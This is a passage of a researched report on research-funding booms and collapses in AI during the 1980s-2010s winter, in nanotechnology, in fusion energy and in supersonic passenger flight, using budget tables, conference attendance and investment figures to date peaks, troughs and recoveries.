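Haigh's main evidence is conference attendance. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, he writes that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. The field's two main meetings in those years were the AAAI conference and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Haigh doesn't give yearly figures for either, so the size of the fall is less clear than its dates.

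Total attendance at six of the largest AI conferences then almost quadrupled between 2011 and 2018, reaching 27,396, according to AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* (2019).

Other measures of attention point to a long slump. The share of news articles that discussed AI fell from 1987, reached its lowest level in 1995 and began to rise sharply in late 2009, according to *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Mentions of artificial intelligence in Google's collection of English texts were still falling in 2010, when they were less than a third as common as at their peak. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, between 1995 and 2010.

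These measures probably make the slump look longer and deeper than it was for researchers. Prizes, news coverage and names all follow fashion. By the time attendance recovered, AI researchers were spread over about a dozen conferences, including specialised ones on neural networks, robots and computer vision. The recovery date therefore depends on which conferences count as AI and from what year.

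Universities also changed less than the market. Haigh found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left for other areas in large numbers. Grants became harder to get, which mainly hurt graduate students and young researchers. Patents in AI, expert systems and neural networks rose from fewer than 20 in 1988 to more than 120 in 1996, although some of that growth came from changes in the rules on patenting algorithms.

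The slump may have been mostly American and British. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Most English-language histories of AI cover little outside the United States and Britain, so there may be other exceptions.

### Research that survived under other names

Much of the research behind today's AI continued through the winter without being called AI. IBM had begun working on speech recognition in the 1970s to find new uses for its large computers. Most AI researchers thought a computer would have to understand language before it could transcribe speech. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM instead used statistics. Its program estimated which word was most likely to come next, given the words before it.

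To make those estimates, the program needed a huge amount of text, which was hard to find before the web. IBM found about 100 million words in legal documents it had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. IBM didn't call this work AI, so the collapse of expert systems gave it no reason to stop. Its researchers applied the same methods to translation in the late 1980s, two decades after the ALPAC report.

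James and Janet Baker took a similar approach at Carnegie Mellon, where DARPA's speech programme supported their work until the mid-1970s. They then worked at IBM before founding Dragon Systems in 1982. The company's income came from custom projects, simpler products and, from 1986, new DARPA contracts. In 1997 it released software that let people dictate to a personal computer at a natural pace. DARPA had judged its first speech programme a failure, but one of its methods reached the market about twenty years later.

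Neural networks took even longer to recover. They had been part of AI in the 1950s, but in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Most computer science departments stopped teaching neural networks, and a leading 1983 AI textbook dismissed them in two sentences.

Adding more layers removed the limitation but made the networks harder to train. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a solution called backpropagation. It measures how wrong a network's answer is, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error. The program adjusts each connection slightly and repeats the process over many examples.

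From the mid-1980s, researchers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, trained these networks to read handwritten digits. The examples came from the US Postal Service, which wanted to sort mail by ZIP code. The researchers later included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In 1996 the technology went into commercial machines that read cheques. Banks could buy these machines without believing in artificial intelligence, as long as they believed the machines read numbers accurately.

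Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' involvement in missile defence. Bengio later worked in Montreal, and Canada became a centre for neural network research while the leading American AI departments mostly worked on other methods. Neural network researchers usually called their work machine learning or pattern recognition, and they had their own conference from 1987. When the organisers of Europe's main AI conference invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee in 2011, few were interested.

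In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a neural network called AlexNet in an image recognition competition and easily beat every rival. Investors then put large sums into machine learning, and the new boom eventually outgrew that of the 1980s. As the technology became popular, people began to call it AI again. Part of the field's recovery therefore came from relabeling, because work that had been going on for decades was counted as AI again.

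The renaming explains only part of the delay. Researchers published the key method for training neural networks in 1986, the year conference attendance peaked, but it needed far more data and computing power than they had. IBM's overnight transcriptions had the same problem. Like gene therapy, AI recovered only after its technology improved. More funding for neural networks might have shortened the delay, but processors as powerful as those of 2012 weren't available in 1990.

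### The intervals

Private investment is the main measure of the second collapse. It was around $1 billion in 1985, roughly six times federal AI funding, even including Strategic Computing. There is no yearly series, so the collapse's dates are approximate. Private investment would have had to reach about $2.1 billion in 2012 to match the 1985 figure after inflation. It probably passed that level during the boom that followed AlexNet, but companies were already funding similar research under other names before then.

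| Measure | Peak | Trough | Full recovery | Time to trough | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI funding in the 1970s | No collapse shown | – | – | – | – |
| Private investment in AI | Between 1985 and 1988 | Unknown | Probably after 2012 | Unknown | About 25 years or more |
| DARPA's AI and robotics budget | About 1987 | 1989 or 1990 | After 1991, perhaps about 1995 | 2 or 3 years | More than 4 years, perhaps 8 |
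| AI conference attendance | 1986 | About 1999 | Early 2010s | About 13 years | About 25 years |

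## Nanotechnology after the early 2000s

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at sizes of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick). At this scale, a material can be stronger than a larger piece of the same substance, conduct electricity better or have a different colour.

When money was plentiful, three groups with different aims called their work nanotechnology. The engineer Eric Drexler used the name for machines that would build things with atomic precision. Chemists, physicists and materials scientists used it for research on very small structures, such as carbon nanotubes. Start-ups used it to attract investors. The three had such different funding histories that a single figure for how long funding collapsed across nanotechnology would mean little.

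### Drexler's machines

Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Chemists ordinarily mix huge numbers of molecules and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines about the size of large molecules, which would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right place until they bonded. In principle, they could make many products that chemists can't, with almost no defects.

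Assemblers could also build more assemblers. If each took 15 minutes to copy itself, one would become 68 billion in nine hours. This would make manufacturing very cheap, but the idea also led to fears of "grey goo", a mass of runaway machines that consume everything around them.

### How the government chose materials science

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and Congress first funded it in the 2001 budget year. The initiative's budget is the sum of what agencies such as NSF and the Defense Department spend on nanotechnology, rather than a central fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* (2016).

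The Initiative defined nanotechnology by size. Thousands of laboratories already worked on structures smaller than 100 nanometres, so they could apply for the money immediately. Drexler's proposal was mostly theory, and hardly any laboratories were trying to build an assembler.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had campaigned for the Initiative, argued in Scientific American in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He made two objections:

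- **Fat fingers:** To control a reaction, an assembler would have to control every atom near the bond, not just the one it was adding. Its fingers would also consist of atoms, so there wouldn't be room for enough of them.
- **Sticky fingers:** The atoms being moved would stick to the fingers and not let go.

Drexler replied in open letters in 2003 that he had never proposed the atom-gripping fingers Smalley had criticized. He argued that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins precisely, and that an assembler would likewise guide whole molecules into place. Smalley answered that those machines work in water, which limits what they can make, and asked what chemistry an assembler would use to make anything else. Drexler said that an assembler could position molecules mechanically instead of relying on a liquid.

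The main disagreement was whether positioning alone can control a wide range of chemical reactions. In 2003 a Japanese group removed single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back with a microscope tip, using only mechanical force. This is evidence against the claim that such control is impossible, but moving one atom at a time is very far from factory production.

The exchange came too late to change the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. Chemical & Engineering News published the full set of letters on 1 December 2003, after Congress had passed the act and two days before President Bush signed it. But Smalley's objections had been public for two years. An earlier House bill would have required a study of whether "molecular manufacturing" was feasible. The final act changed the subject of the study to "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves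 without a machine. Chemists already knew this was possible. The act authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years.

Smalley's objections probably gave officials a respectable reason for a choice they had largely made already. Many scientists also wanted to distance the field from talk of grey goo, which they feared would turn the public against it. In 2006 a National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what Drexler's systems might achieve. It recommended experiments, but no large programme followed.

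### Did the Initiative's budget collapse?

The table shows the Initiative's yearly funding, in millions of dollars, excluding 2017 and 2018. It uses totals from the Congressional Research Service and the Initiative's later budget supplements, and adjusts for inflation with consumer prices. It leaves out emergency funding of $511 million for economic stimulus in 2009 and almost $5 billion for the COVID-19 pandemic between 2020 and 2022.

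| Year | Current dollars | 2024 dollars | Year | Current dollars | 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 464 | 820 | 2013 | 1,550 | 2,090 |
| 2002 | 697 | 1,220 | 2014 | 1,574 | 2,090 |
| 2003 | 760 | 1,300 | 2015 | 1,496 | 1,980 |
| 2004 | 989 | 1,640 | 2016 (estimate) | 1,435 | 1,880 |
| 2005 | 1,200 | 1,930 | 2019 | 1,858 | 2,280 |
| 2006 | 1,351 | 2,100 | 2020 | 2,034 | 2,470 |
| 2007 | 1,425 | 2,160 | 2021 | 2,068 | 2,390 |
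| 2008 | 1,554 | 2,260 | 2022 | 2,169 | 2,320 |
| 2009 | 1,702 | 2,490 | 2023 | 2,160 | 2,220 |
| 2010 | 1,913 | 2,750 | 2024 | 2,246 | 2,250 |
| 2011 | 1,847 | 2,580 | 2025 (estimate) | 2,122 | 2,070 |
| 2012 | 1,857 | 2,540 | | | |

Funding peaked in 2010 and had fallen by 28% in constant dollars by 2015. The 2016 estimate would bring the fall to 32%, just short of the one-third that counts as a collapse. The 2016 estimate may be too low, because agencies often find later that they spent more on nanotechnology than they expected. For 2019, the National Nanotechnology Initiative first estimated $1.57 billion and later reported $1.86 billion.

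Counting emergency money changes the answer. With the stimulus included, funding peaked in 2009 and fell 39% by 2015, which is a collapse. If the pandemic money is also included, that collapse ended in 2020, when the total reached about $6 billion in 2024 dollars, and a second one began as the pandemic money ran out. Including only the stimulus gives a single collapse that had not ended after 16 years.

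Leaving both out makes more sense, because they were temporary responses to a recession and a pandemic and are little evidence of how willing the government was to fund nanotechnology. With both left out, the Initiative's funding declined for a long time but did not collapse, and in 2025 it was still about a quarter below its peak.

The Defense Department caused most of the decline. Its reported nanotechnology spending fell from $426 million in 2012 to $170 million in 2013, more than four-fifths of that year's drop. Excluding the department, the Initiative's funding fell by about 20% in constant dollars between 2010 and 2016. Total federal research spending fell by less than 1% over the same period, before adjusting for inflation, so nanotechnology's share of it still fell.

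The White House proposed a much deeper cut for 2026, to $1.45 billion, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). That would have been about half the 2010 level in constant dollars, with most of the cut falling on NSF and NIH. Congress instead reduced NSF's overall budget by 3.4%, rather than the proposed 57%, and increased NIH's, according to Almeida's *The FY2026 Science Budget Is Signed* (2026). Nanotechnology therefore probably avoided most of the proposed cut.

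All of these totals depend on what agencies choose to count. When NIH changed how it classified its research, its reported nanotechnology spending rose from $215 million in 2007 to $305 million in 2008. NASA's rose from $14 million in 2023 to $80 million in 2024, when it began including work from its science directorate. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* (National Science and Technology Council, 2024) acknowledges that deciding what is or isn't nanotechnology "can be challenging".

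### The companies

In April 2004 Nanosys, a Californian start-up, applied to sell shares to the public, hoping to raise more than $100 million. The company had many patents but no products on the market, and most of its income came from grants and research partnerships. It withdrew the offering that August, blaming market conditions.

Nanosys could have been the kind of company that Goldfarb and Kirsch think a bubble needs, and the withdrawal of its initial public offering may have spared small investors a larger boom and bust. The company survived by narrowing its business to quantum dots, tiny crystals that improve the colours of television screens. Shoei, a Japanese chemical company, bought that business in 2023.

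Venture capital investment in nanotechnology kept growing after the failed offering. After the financial crisis, it fell by about 40% worldwide, from about $1.4 billion in 2008 to $800 million in 2009, according to industry tallies. That drop is large enough to count as a collapse.

Investment had not recovered by 2012. The consultancy Lux Research estimated that the world spent $18.5 billion on nanotechnology that year, the Congressional Research Service reports. Governments provided about $7.5 billion and corporations about $10 billion, which leaves at most about $1 billion for venture capital. Later investment is hard to track because investors increasingly backed battery or drug companies without calling them nanotechnology.

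Large companies were more important than start-ups. Corporate research spending on nanotechnology in the United States rose by 32% between 2010 and 2012, and private funding was more than twice as large as public funding. The Initiative's budget accounts for less than half of the funding in those years, but it is the only long series of yearly figures. If the corporate estimates are roughly right, total US funding rose while federal funding declined.

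Estimates of sales are much less reliable. Lux put US revenue from products using nanotechnology at $236 billion in 2012. The National Nanotechnology Initiative gives about $42 billion for 2017, from more than 3,700 companies doing nanotechnology research. The figures differ mostly because they define nanotechnology revenue differently. A $30,000 car with a nanoscale coating can count as $30,000 of revenue or as the few dollars the coating is worth.

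### Where the work went

The smallest parts of commercial chips shrank below 100 nanometres in the early 2000s, so chipmakers became some of the largest users of nanotechnology, usually without calling it that. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's programme for nanoscale electronics received $82 million in 2019. The Initiative then closed it as a separate budget category and moved its coordination to a government group on semiconductors, though the research continued under another name.

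A123 Systems, an MIT spinoff, used nanoscale particles to make lithium batteries that charged and discharged quickly. It raised about $380 million in a 2009 share offering and went bankrupt in 2012. Battery makers still use nanoscale materials, and the Energy Department has funded work on adding silicon nanoparticles so that batteries store more energy.

Nanoscale coatings make clothes resist stains and help windows save energy. NASA has supported work on very dark carbon nanotube coatings that absorb stray light inside telescopes. These coatings improve existing products, but they are far more modest than the new industrial revolution that some promoters promised.

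The messenger RNA in some COVID-19 vaccines carries instructions for making a viral protein. It breaks down quickly in the body and does not easily enter cells, so manufacturers wrap it in lipid nanoparticles, fatty particles about 100 nanometres wide. A cell takes in the particle and encloses it in a small acidic compartment. The acid gives some of the lipids a positive charge, which helps them break through the compartment's wall and release the RNA.

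The National Science and Technology Council lists these vaccines among nanotechnology's achievements. The claim is fair if nanotechnology means work at that scale, but the Initiative deserves only part of the credit. Scientists had studied fatty particles as drug carriers since the 1970s, and the first such cancer drug won US approval in 1995, five years before the Initiative began.

### Has an absorbed field recovered or ended?

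The case for recovery is strongest in medicine. NIH's nanotechnology spending more than doubled between 2015 and 2024, from $364 million to $765 million, even though the agency ended programmes specifically for nanotechnology. Nanotechnology researchers now win much of this money in open competition with researchers taking other approaches to the same diseases, which suggests their methods are useful enough to attract funding without a protected budget.

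The President's science advisers reached a similar conclusion in 2023 and recommended ending or substantially revising the 2003 act because the field had matured. In 2025 the National Academies suggested keeping the Initiative mainly to maintain shared equipment and facilities, and renaming it the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure".

But some kinds of research did not fit into another field. Chipmakers, for example, have more reason to pay for smaller transistors than to study whether nanoparticles harm workers or rivers. The Initiative spent $115 million on environmental, health and safety research in 2013. In 2024 it spent $54 million on "responsible development", a broader category that includes this research. Spending fell by about two-thirds in constant dollars, while the Initiative's total funding rose slightly. Changes in how agencies classify projects may explain some of the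 decline, but probably not all of it.

Absorption is therefore best treated as a separate outcome. Scientists working on drug delivery or chips could carry on with little interruption, so saying that their field died would be misleading. Whether the Initiative's budget has passed its 2010 peak is also a poor test of recovery, because the money may already have returned under other headings.

### Funding for atomically precise manufacturing since 2003

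Drexler's proposal has received only small and scattered grants. In 2008 a British research council awarded about $3 million to test whether a microscope tip could build diamond structures atom by atom. That year DARPA and the state of Texas also gave roughly $10 million to a group led by the company Zyvex to build precise silicon structures by removing selected hydrogen atoms from a surface. This work was closer to chipmaking than to building a self-copying assembler.

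The US Energy Department later supported projects on atomically precise manufacturing, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which does not give the amount. The department was interested partly because materials with fewer defects could save energy. Even if all such grants since 2003 totaled $100 million, that would be about 0.25% of what the Initiative has spent.

This field had no funding collapse because it never had a funding boom. The lack of money also makes it hard to judge whether Smalley's objections were right. Progress would be slow if they were, but it would also be slow on any difficult project with almost no budget.

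### The intervals

The Initiative's regular budget is the main measure of funding for materials science, and venture capital is the main measure for the companies. Sums are in constant dollars.

| Measure | Peak | Trough | Full recovery | Time to trough | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomically precise manufacturing | No boom | – | – | – | – |
| The Initiative, regular budget | 2010 | Between 2015 and 2018 | Not by 2025 | 5 to 8 years | No collapse, but below its peak for at least 15 years |
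| The Initiative, with emergency money | 2009 | Between 2015 and 2018 | 2020 | 6 to 9 years | 11 years |
| The Initiative, with emergency money, second collapse | 2020 | 2025 or later | Unfinished | At least 5 years | More than 5 years |
| Venture capital | 2008 | 2009 or later | Not by 2012 | At least 1 year | More than 4 years |

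## Fusion energy since the 1970s

US spending on magnetic fusion, the larger of the two main approaches, peaked in 1977, fell by 70% in constant dollars over the next 22 years and still hasn't recovered. Fusion researchers had fewer alternatives than nanotechnology researchers, who could take their methods into medicine, chips or batteries when government money became scarcer. The main civilian use of fusion research is generating electricity, and no one has yet built a fusion plant that does so.

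Fusion releases energy by joining the nuclei of light atoms, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees Celsius before they collide hard enough to join. By then the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have lost their electrons, and it must not touch the walls of its container. There are two main ways to confine it:

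- **Magnetic confinement** uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma in place. The most common machine is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets. An electric current through the plasma creates a second magnetic field, and the two fields together keep the plasma off the walls.
- **Inertial confinement** uses a short pulse of energy, usually from lasers, to crush a tiny capsule of fuel. The capsule's outer layer burns off and flies outward, which drives the fuel inward. The reaction finishes before the fuel has time to fly apart.

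Researchers measure progress by gain, the fusion power produced divided by the power used to heat the plasma. A gain of 1 is breakeven, and a power plant would need more than 10.

### The boom and the long decline

The US budget for magnetic fusion barely grew in the 1960s, then rose more than sixfold between 1971 and 1977, mostly after the 1973 oil embargo. The table shows the budget in selected years, in millions of 1992 dollars, from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*. The 2025 row extends that series, using broad price indexes to adjust for inflation.

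| Year | Magnetic | Inertial |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100 | 34 |
| 1977 | 667 | 236 |
| 1980 | 583 | 323 |
| 1984 | 617 | 224 |
| 1987 | 411 | 187 |
| 1995 | 326 | 165 |
| 1996 | 218 | 220 |
| 1998 | 206 | 367 |
| 1999 | 202 | 447 |
| 2000 | 218 | 414 |
| 2025 | About 390 | About 340 |

Magnetic fusion funding stayed fairly close to its peak until 1984, then fell quickly. By 1987 it was more than a third below the peak, so the decline counts as a funding collapse.

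The deepest single cut came in 1996, when Congress reduced the budget by about a third. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) describes the cut as 40%, but its budget table gives 34%. Congress also ended plans for a new tokamak that would have cost about $700 million, and told the Energy Department to concentrate on plasma science. In 1998 Congress withdrew the United States from ITER, an international project to build a much larger tokamak.

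In late 1999, the American Institute of Physics described the US fusion programme as "on the rebound" because Congress had raised its budget to $250 million (AIP 1999). Adjusted for inflation, that was still less than a third of the 1977 budget.

The United States later rejoined ITER, and the budget grew to $713 million in 2022 (*Summary of President's FY 23 Fusion Budget Requests*, 2022) and $806 million in 2026 (House Science Committee, *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, 2026). Inflation cancelled out most of that increase. The 1977 budget was worth about $1.3 billion in 2024 dollars, so funding is still about 40% below its peak. If adjusted for consumer prices, which rose faster than the indexes used here, funding is less than half its peak.

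The budget is unlikely to recover soon. For 2027 the White House requested $755 million, and a House bill would provide $800 million. The White House also wanted to cut the US contribution to ITER from $171 million to $78 million, but the House Appropriations Committee rejected the cut, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). A separate Energy Department agency promised fusion a record $135 million over 18 months, according to Axios' *Record fusion funding lands as Trump eyes cuts* (2026), but that is too little to close the gap.

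### Why the boom ended

Funding stopped growing in 1977, but cheaper oil can't explain this, because oil prices rose to a record after the Iranian revolution of 1979. Congress responded with the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980, which called for a demonstration power plant by 2000. The Act was supposed to start a 20-year, $20 billion effort, but Congress never appropriated the money needed to meet the Act's target.

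Cheaper oil fits the later decline in funding better. Oil prices fell gradually from 1981 and crashed in 1986, and fusion funding dropped by 27% between 1984 and 1986. The Department of Energy (1985) wrote in its plan that there was "less urgency" than when it had set the goal of a working reactor by 2000.

The change of government in 1981 did little harm to fusion funding at first. President Reagan's first full budget cut the request for renewable energy research by 63% but raised the request for fusion by 16%. His administration thought companies should pay for most energy development, while the government should support basic research. It didn't seek a large cut to fusion until the 1986 budget.

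Fusion researchers repeatedly postponed their target dates. In 1974 officials expected a demonstration reactor in the late 1990s, about 25 years away. In 1984 the Energy Department told Congress that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away. In 1993 the department's goals were a demonstration plant by 2025, 32 years away, and a commercial one by about 2040, according to AIP's *Department of Energy FY94 Budget* (1993).

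As fusion's timeline lengthened, legislators who had expected to fund 20 years of research faced funding 40 or more, with a larger machine needed at each stage. Rowberg thinks the added expense, together with falling oil prices, was a major reason support declined in the 1980s.

The 1996 cut had more to do with politics. Republicans had won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to balance the budget, and fusion researchers were asking for a costly new machine. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned that reaching a prototype power plant would take tens of billions of dollars over several decades. Oil was cheap, so few legislators saw an urgent reason to spend the money.

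### What the 1976 plan said money would buy

Fusion researchers often blame the delays in fusion power on a lack of money. The best evidence for this is the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). It sets out five levels of effort, called "Logics", and estimates when each would produce a demonstration reactor. Costs are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 to the reactor's first operation.

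| Logic | Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at a fixed level | Perhaps never | – |
| II | Moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic IV would have cost less in total than Logic II because it would have finished twelve years earlier, avoiding the yearly expense of keeping laboratories running. Logic V would have cost the most because it funded many more competing designs at once.

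Spending was slightly above the Logic II level in 1978 and 1979, then fell below it. By 1990 it was less than a third of what Logic II required. Between 1978 and 2000, the programme received about $4.8 billion in 1978 dollars, compared with $12.6 billion under Logic II. Because the programme never received the full Logic II funding, the lack of a reactor doesn't prove that the planners were wrong about what that money would buy.

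The plan doesn't prove that more money would have produced a reactor on time. It came from the office that would have spent the money and so had a reason to be optimistic. In the plan itself, the dates also depended on the physics. If tokamak results were disappointing, the Logic III reactor would slip from 1998 to 2005. The programme would have to reconsider its approach if results were poor, and the plan gave no date for that case.

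The physics turned out to be harder than researchers had hoped. Congress paid for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton. Planners expected it to start in 1981, and many researchers hoped it would break even. It started at the end of 1982, first ran on a full deuterium–tritium mixture in 1993, and never broke even. By 1999 the largest tokamaks had reached a gain of only about 0.6.

ITER has also fallen far behind schedule despite much more generous funding. The seven partners originally expected to finish building it in 2016, but now plan full operation for 2039. Its cost has roughly doubled from the original $10 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026).

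More money would almost certainly have sped up fusion research. The United States started no major new magnetic machine for over a decade after 1983, so its researchers couldn't run the experiments the plan required. But given what happened at Princeton and ITER, a working reactor in 1998 seems unlikely even with Logic III's full budget.

### Magnetic and inertial fusion compared

Inertial fusion is useful to weapons designers because a laser can briefly create conditions similar to those inside a hydrogen bomb. When Congress set up the Energy Department in the late 1970s, it moved most inertial fusion research into the nuclear weapons budget, while magnetic fusion stayed in the civilian one. Both programmes answered to the same department and Congress and shared some physics, but only inertial fusion had a military customer. Comparing them is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether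 military demand shortens a funding collapse.

At first, inertial fusion's military connection gave it no advantage. Its budget fell by 42% between 1980 and 1987, compared with 29% for magnetic fusion, even though Reagan was expanding the armed forces. By 1995, the inertial fusion budget was 49% below its peak.

In 1996 magnetic fusion funding fell by 33%, while inertial fusion funding rose by 34%. Inertial fusion funding passed its 1980 peak in 1998, and by 1999 it was more than twice that of magnetic fusion.

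The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so its weapons laboratories needed another way to study how their bombs would behave. They proposed the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. *Historical Perspective on the U. S. Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) lists NIF's approval and the cut in magnetic fusion funding as the main events of the 1990s.

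Military demand probably explains most of the difference after 1995, but the programmes also differed in other ways:

- **Purpose:** Experiments at NIF could help weapons scientists even if lasers never produced electricity. Magnetic fusion had to justify itself mainly as a future source of power.
- **Size:** Inertial fusion had a smaller peak to regain. In 1977 magnetic fusion received almost three times as much.
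- **Foreign partners:** NIF was a national project. Senators hesitated to build the next US tokamak before other countries had committed to ITER.
- **Construction:** Much of the increase in inertial funding paid for a single building and its lasers. The budget fell in 2000, and in 2025 it was about a quarter below its 1999 level.

The timing suggests that a military sponsor alone isn't enough to protect a field from cuts. Inertial fusion had one throughout the 1980s and still lost almost half its funding. The money returned when the weapons programme needed inertial fusion for a specific job that no cheaper experiment could do.

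### Private investors arrive

Private companies now spend far more on fusion than the US government does. The Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, surveys companies worldwide each year. These companies raised $2.64 billion in the year to July 2025, including some public money, which brought the total to $9.77 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* (2025). They raised a record $4.48 billion the following year, for a total of $14.24 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026).

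Some of the growth comes from better coverage. The survey included 23 companies in 2021 and 56 in 2026 (Davis, *Record $4.48bn funding boomtime for fusion industry*, 2026). The European Union's fusion agency counts 77 companies, and their total funding had already reached €13 billion (about $15 billion) by September 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Funding growth for private fusion companies* (2025).

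Private funding has also collapsed once already. Companies raised about $2.8 billion in the year to mid-2022, but only about $950 million in the year to mid-2024. One $1.8 billion deal accounted for most of the 2022 total, so funding for most companies fell less sharply than the total did. Rising interest rates probably contributed, as they did in crypto and gene therapy. Funding passed its 2022 peak in 2026, even after adjusting for inflation.

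Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the company behind the $1.8 billion deal, grew out of research at MIT. In September 2021 it and MIT tested a large magnet that reached 20 tesla, compared with about 12 for ITER's main coils. The magnet used a newer kind of superconductor, which carries current without resistance even in very strong magnetic fields. In a tokamak, the fusion power from a given volume of plasma rises roughly with the fourth power of the field, if the plasma is equally stable. Doubling the field could therefore produce about sixteen times as much power from the same volume, so a useful machine can be much smaller and cheaper than ITER.

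The company closed the deal three months after the test. Investors came once researchers had improved a critical component, as happened in gene therapy with safer viruses. But the company still has to show that its tokamak works, and it aims to produce net energy in 2027.

In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility became the first to get more energy from a fusion reaction than it had put into the target. Its lasers delivered about 2 megajoules and the fuel released about 3. But the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, and a power plant might have to repeat the shot ten times a second.

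Ignition made inertial fusion more credible, but it didn't set off the private boom. The $1.8 billion deal came a year before ignition, and total investment fell the year after. Magnetic confinement has attracted €10.1 billion of the €13 billion invested worldwide, according to Fusion for Energy's *Investment in fusion private sector initiatives reaches 13 billion EUR*. Ignition probably helped some newer companies, such as Inertia Enterprises, which is developing laser fusion and raised $450 million in the latest survey year.

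AI companies need more electricity, so fusion investors can point to large customers, which the fusion programme of the 1970s never had. Data centres used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and could use as much as 12% by 2028, according to some forecasts. Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy power from the fusion company Helion starting in 2028, and Google has agreed to buy power from Commonwealth Fusion Systems.

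These agreements don't pay for much research, because the buyers receive power only if the plants work. But Google, Nvidia and SoftBank have also invested in fusion companies directly. If AI companies cut their spending, fusion could lose both investors and future customers.

### Does private money count as recovery?

Total US fusion funding also includes private investment. American companies have received about 53% of private fusion investment worldwide. If they received the same share of the latest $4.48 billion, they raised about $2.4 billion, three times the government's fusion budget. Private and government funding together would then be roughly twice the 1977 peak in constant dollars. The $1.8 billion deal alone was enough to raise the combined total above that peak by 2022.

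Private investment hasn't restored the public programme. Companies mostly pay for their own reactor designs, but every design also depends on shared research. For example, reactor walls must survive years of neutron bombardment, and most plants would have to make their own tritium, which is extremely scarce. No single company can capture all the benefits of solving these problems. Even Andrew Holland, who runs the Fusion Industry Association, says companies still need governments to help with materials and fuel.

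The recovery also came too late for many people affected by the cuts. A researcher who lost a job at 35 in 1996 would have been 61 when funding returned in 2022.

### The intervals

Public funding is the main measure for most of the period. The third row adds private investment in US companies, which became the larger source of funding in the 2020s. Survey years for private investment end in July, and all sums are in constant dollars.

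| Measure | Peak | Trough | Full recovery | Time to trough | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US magnetic fusion budget | 1977 | About 1999 | Unfinished | About 22 years | More than 49 years |
| US inertial fusion budget | 1980 | 1995 | 1998 | 15 years | 18 years |
| US magnetic fusion budget plus private investment | 1977 | About 1999 | About 2022 | About 22 years | About 45 years |
| Private investment worldwide | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 | 2 years | 4 years |

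## Supersonic passenger flight since 1971

The American supersonic airliner program lost nearly all its funding when Congress cancelled it in March 1971, whereas fusion research kept a reduced budget after its boom. US funding for supersonic airliners has stayed below its pre-1971 level since.

A supersonic aircraft flies faster than the speed of sound, or Mach 1. That speed is about 760 miles per hour at sea level and about 660 at the heights where airliners cruise, because the air there is colder and sound travels more slowly in cold air.

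### How Congress cancelled the American airliner

President Kennedy announced in June 1963 that the government would help build a supersonic airliner. Britain and France had agreed to develop Concorde just over six months earlier, and he didn't want American manufacturers to lose the market. At the end of 1966, Boeing won the competition to build the aircraft, which it designed to carry more than 250 people at Mach 2.7. The government agreed to pay up to 90% of the cost of two prototypes and to recover its money through royalties on later sales.

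Opponents, led by Senator William Proxmire, asked why taxpayers should finance a commercial product that private investors wouldn't. Economists as far apart politically as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson agreed with him. Supporters replied that without the aircraft the country would lose exports and jobs to Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144.

Noise was the second objection. In 1964 the government flew military jets over Oklahoma City to produce about eight sonic booms a day for almost six months, and roughly a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. The official forecast of about 500 sales was already based on airlines flying at supersonic speed only over water, but people near airports would still face very loud take-offs.

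The third objection was that the exhaust might damage the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light. Weeks before the vote, the physicist James McDonald told Congress that water vapour from the exhaust could thin the layer and cause thousands of extra skin cancers a year. The chemist Harold Johnston soon argued that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust were a greater danger. Nobody could rule out such damage in 1971, though later studies estimated much less of it.

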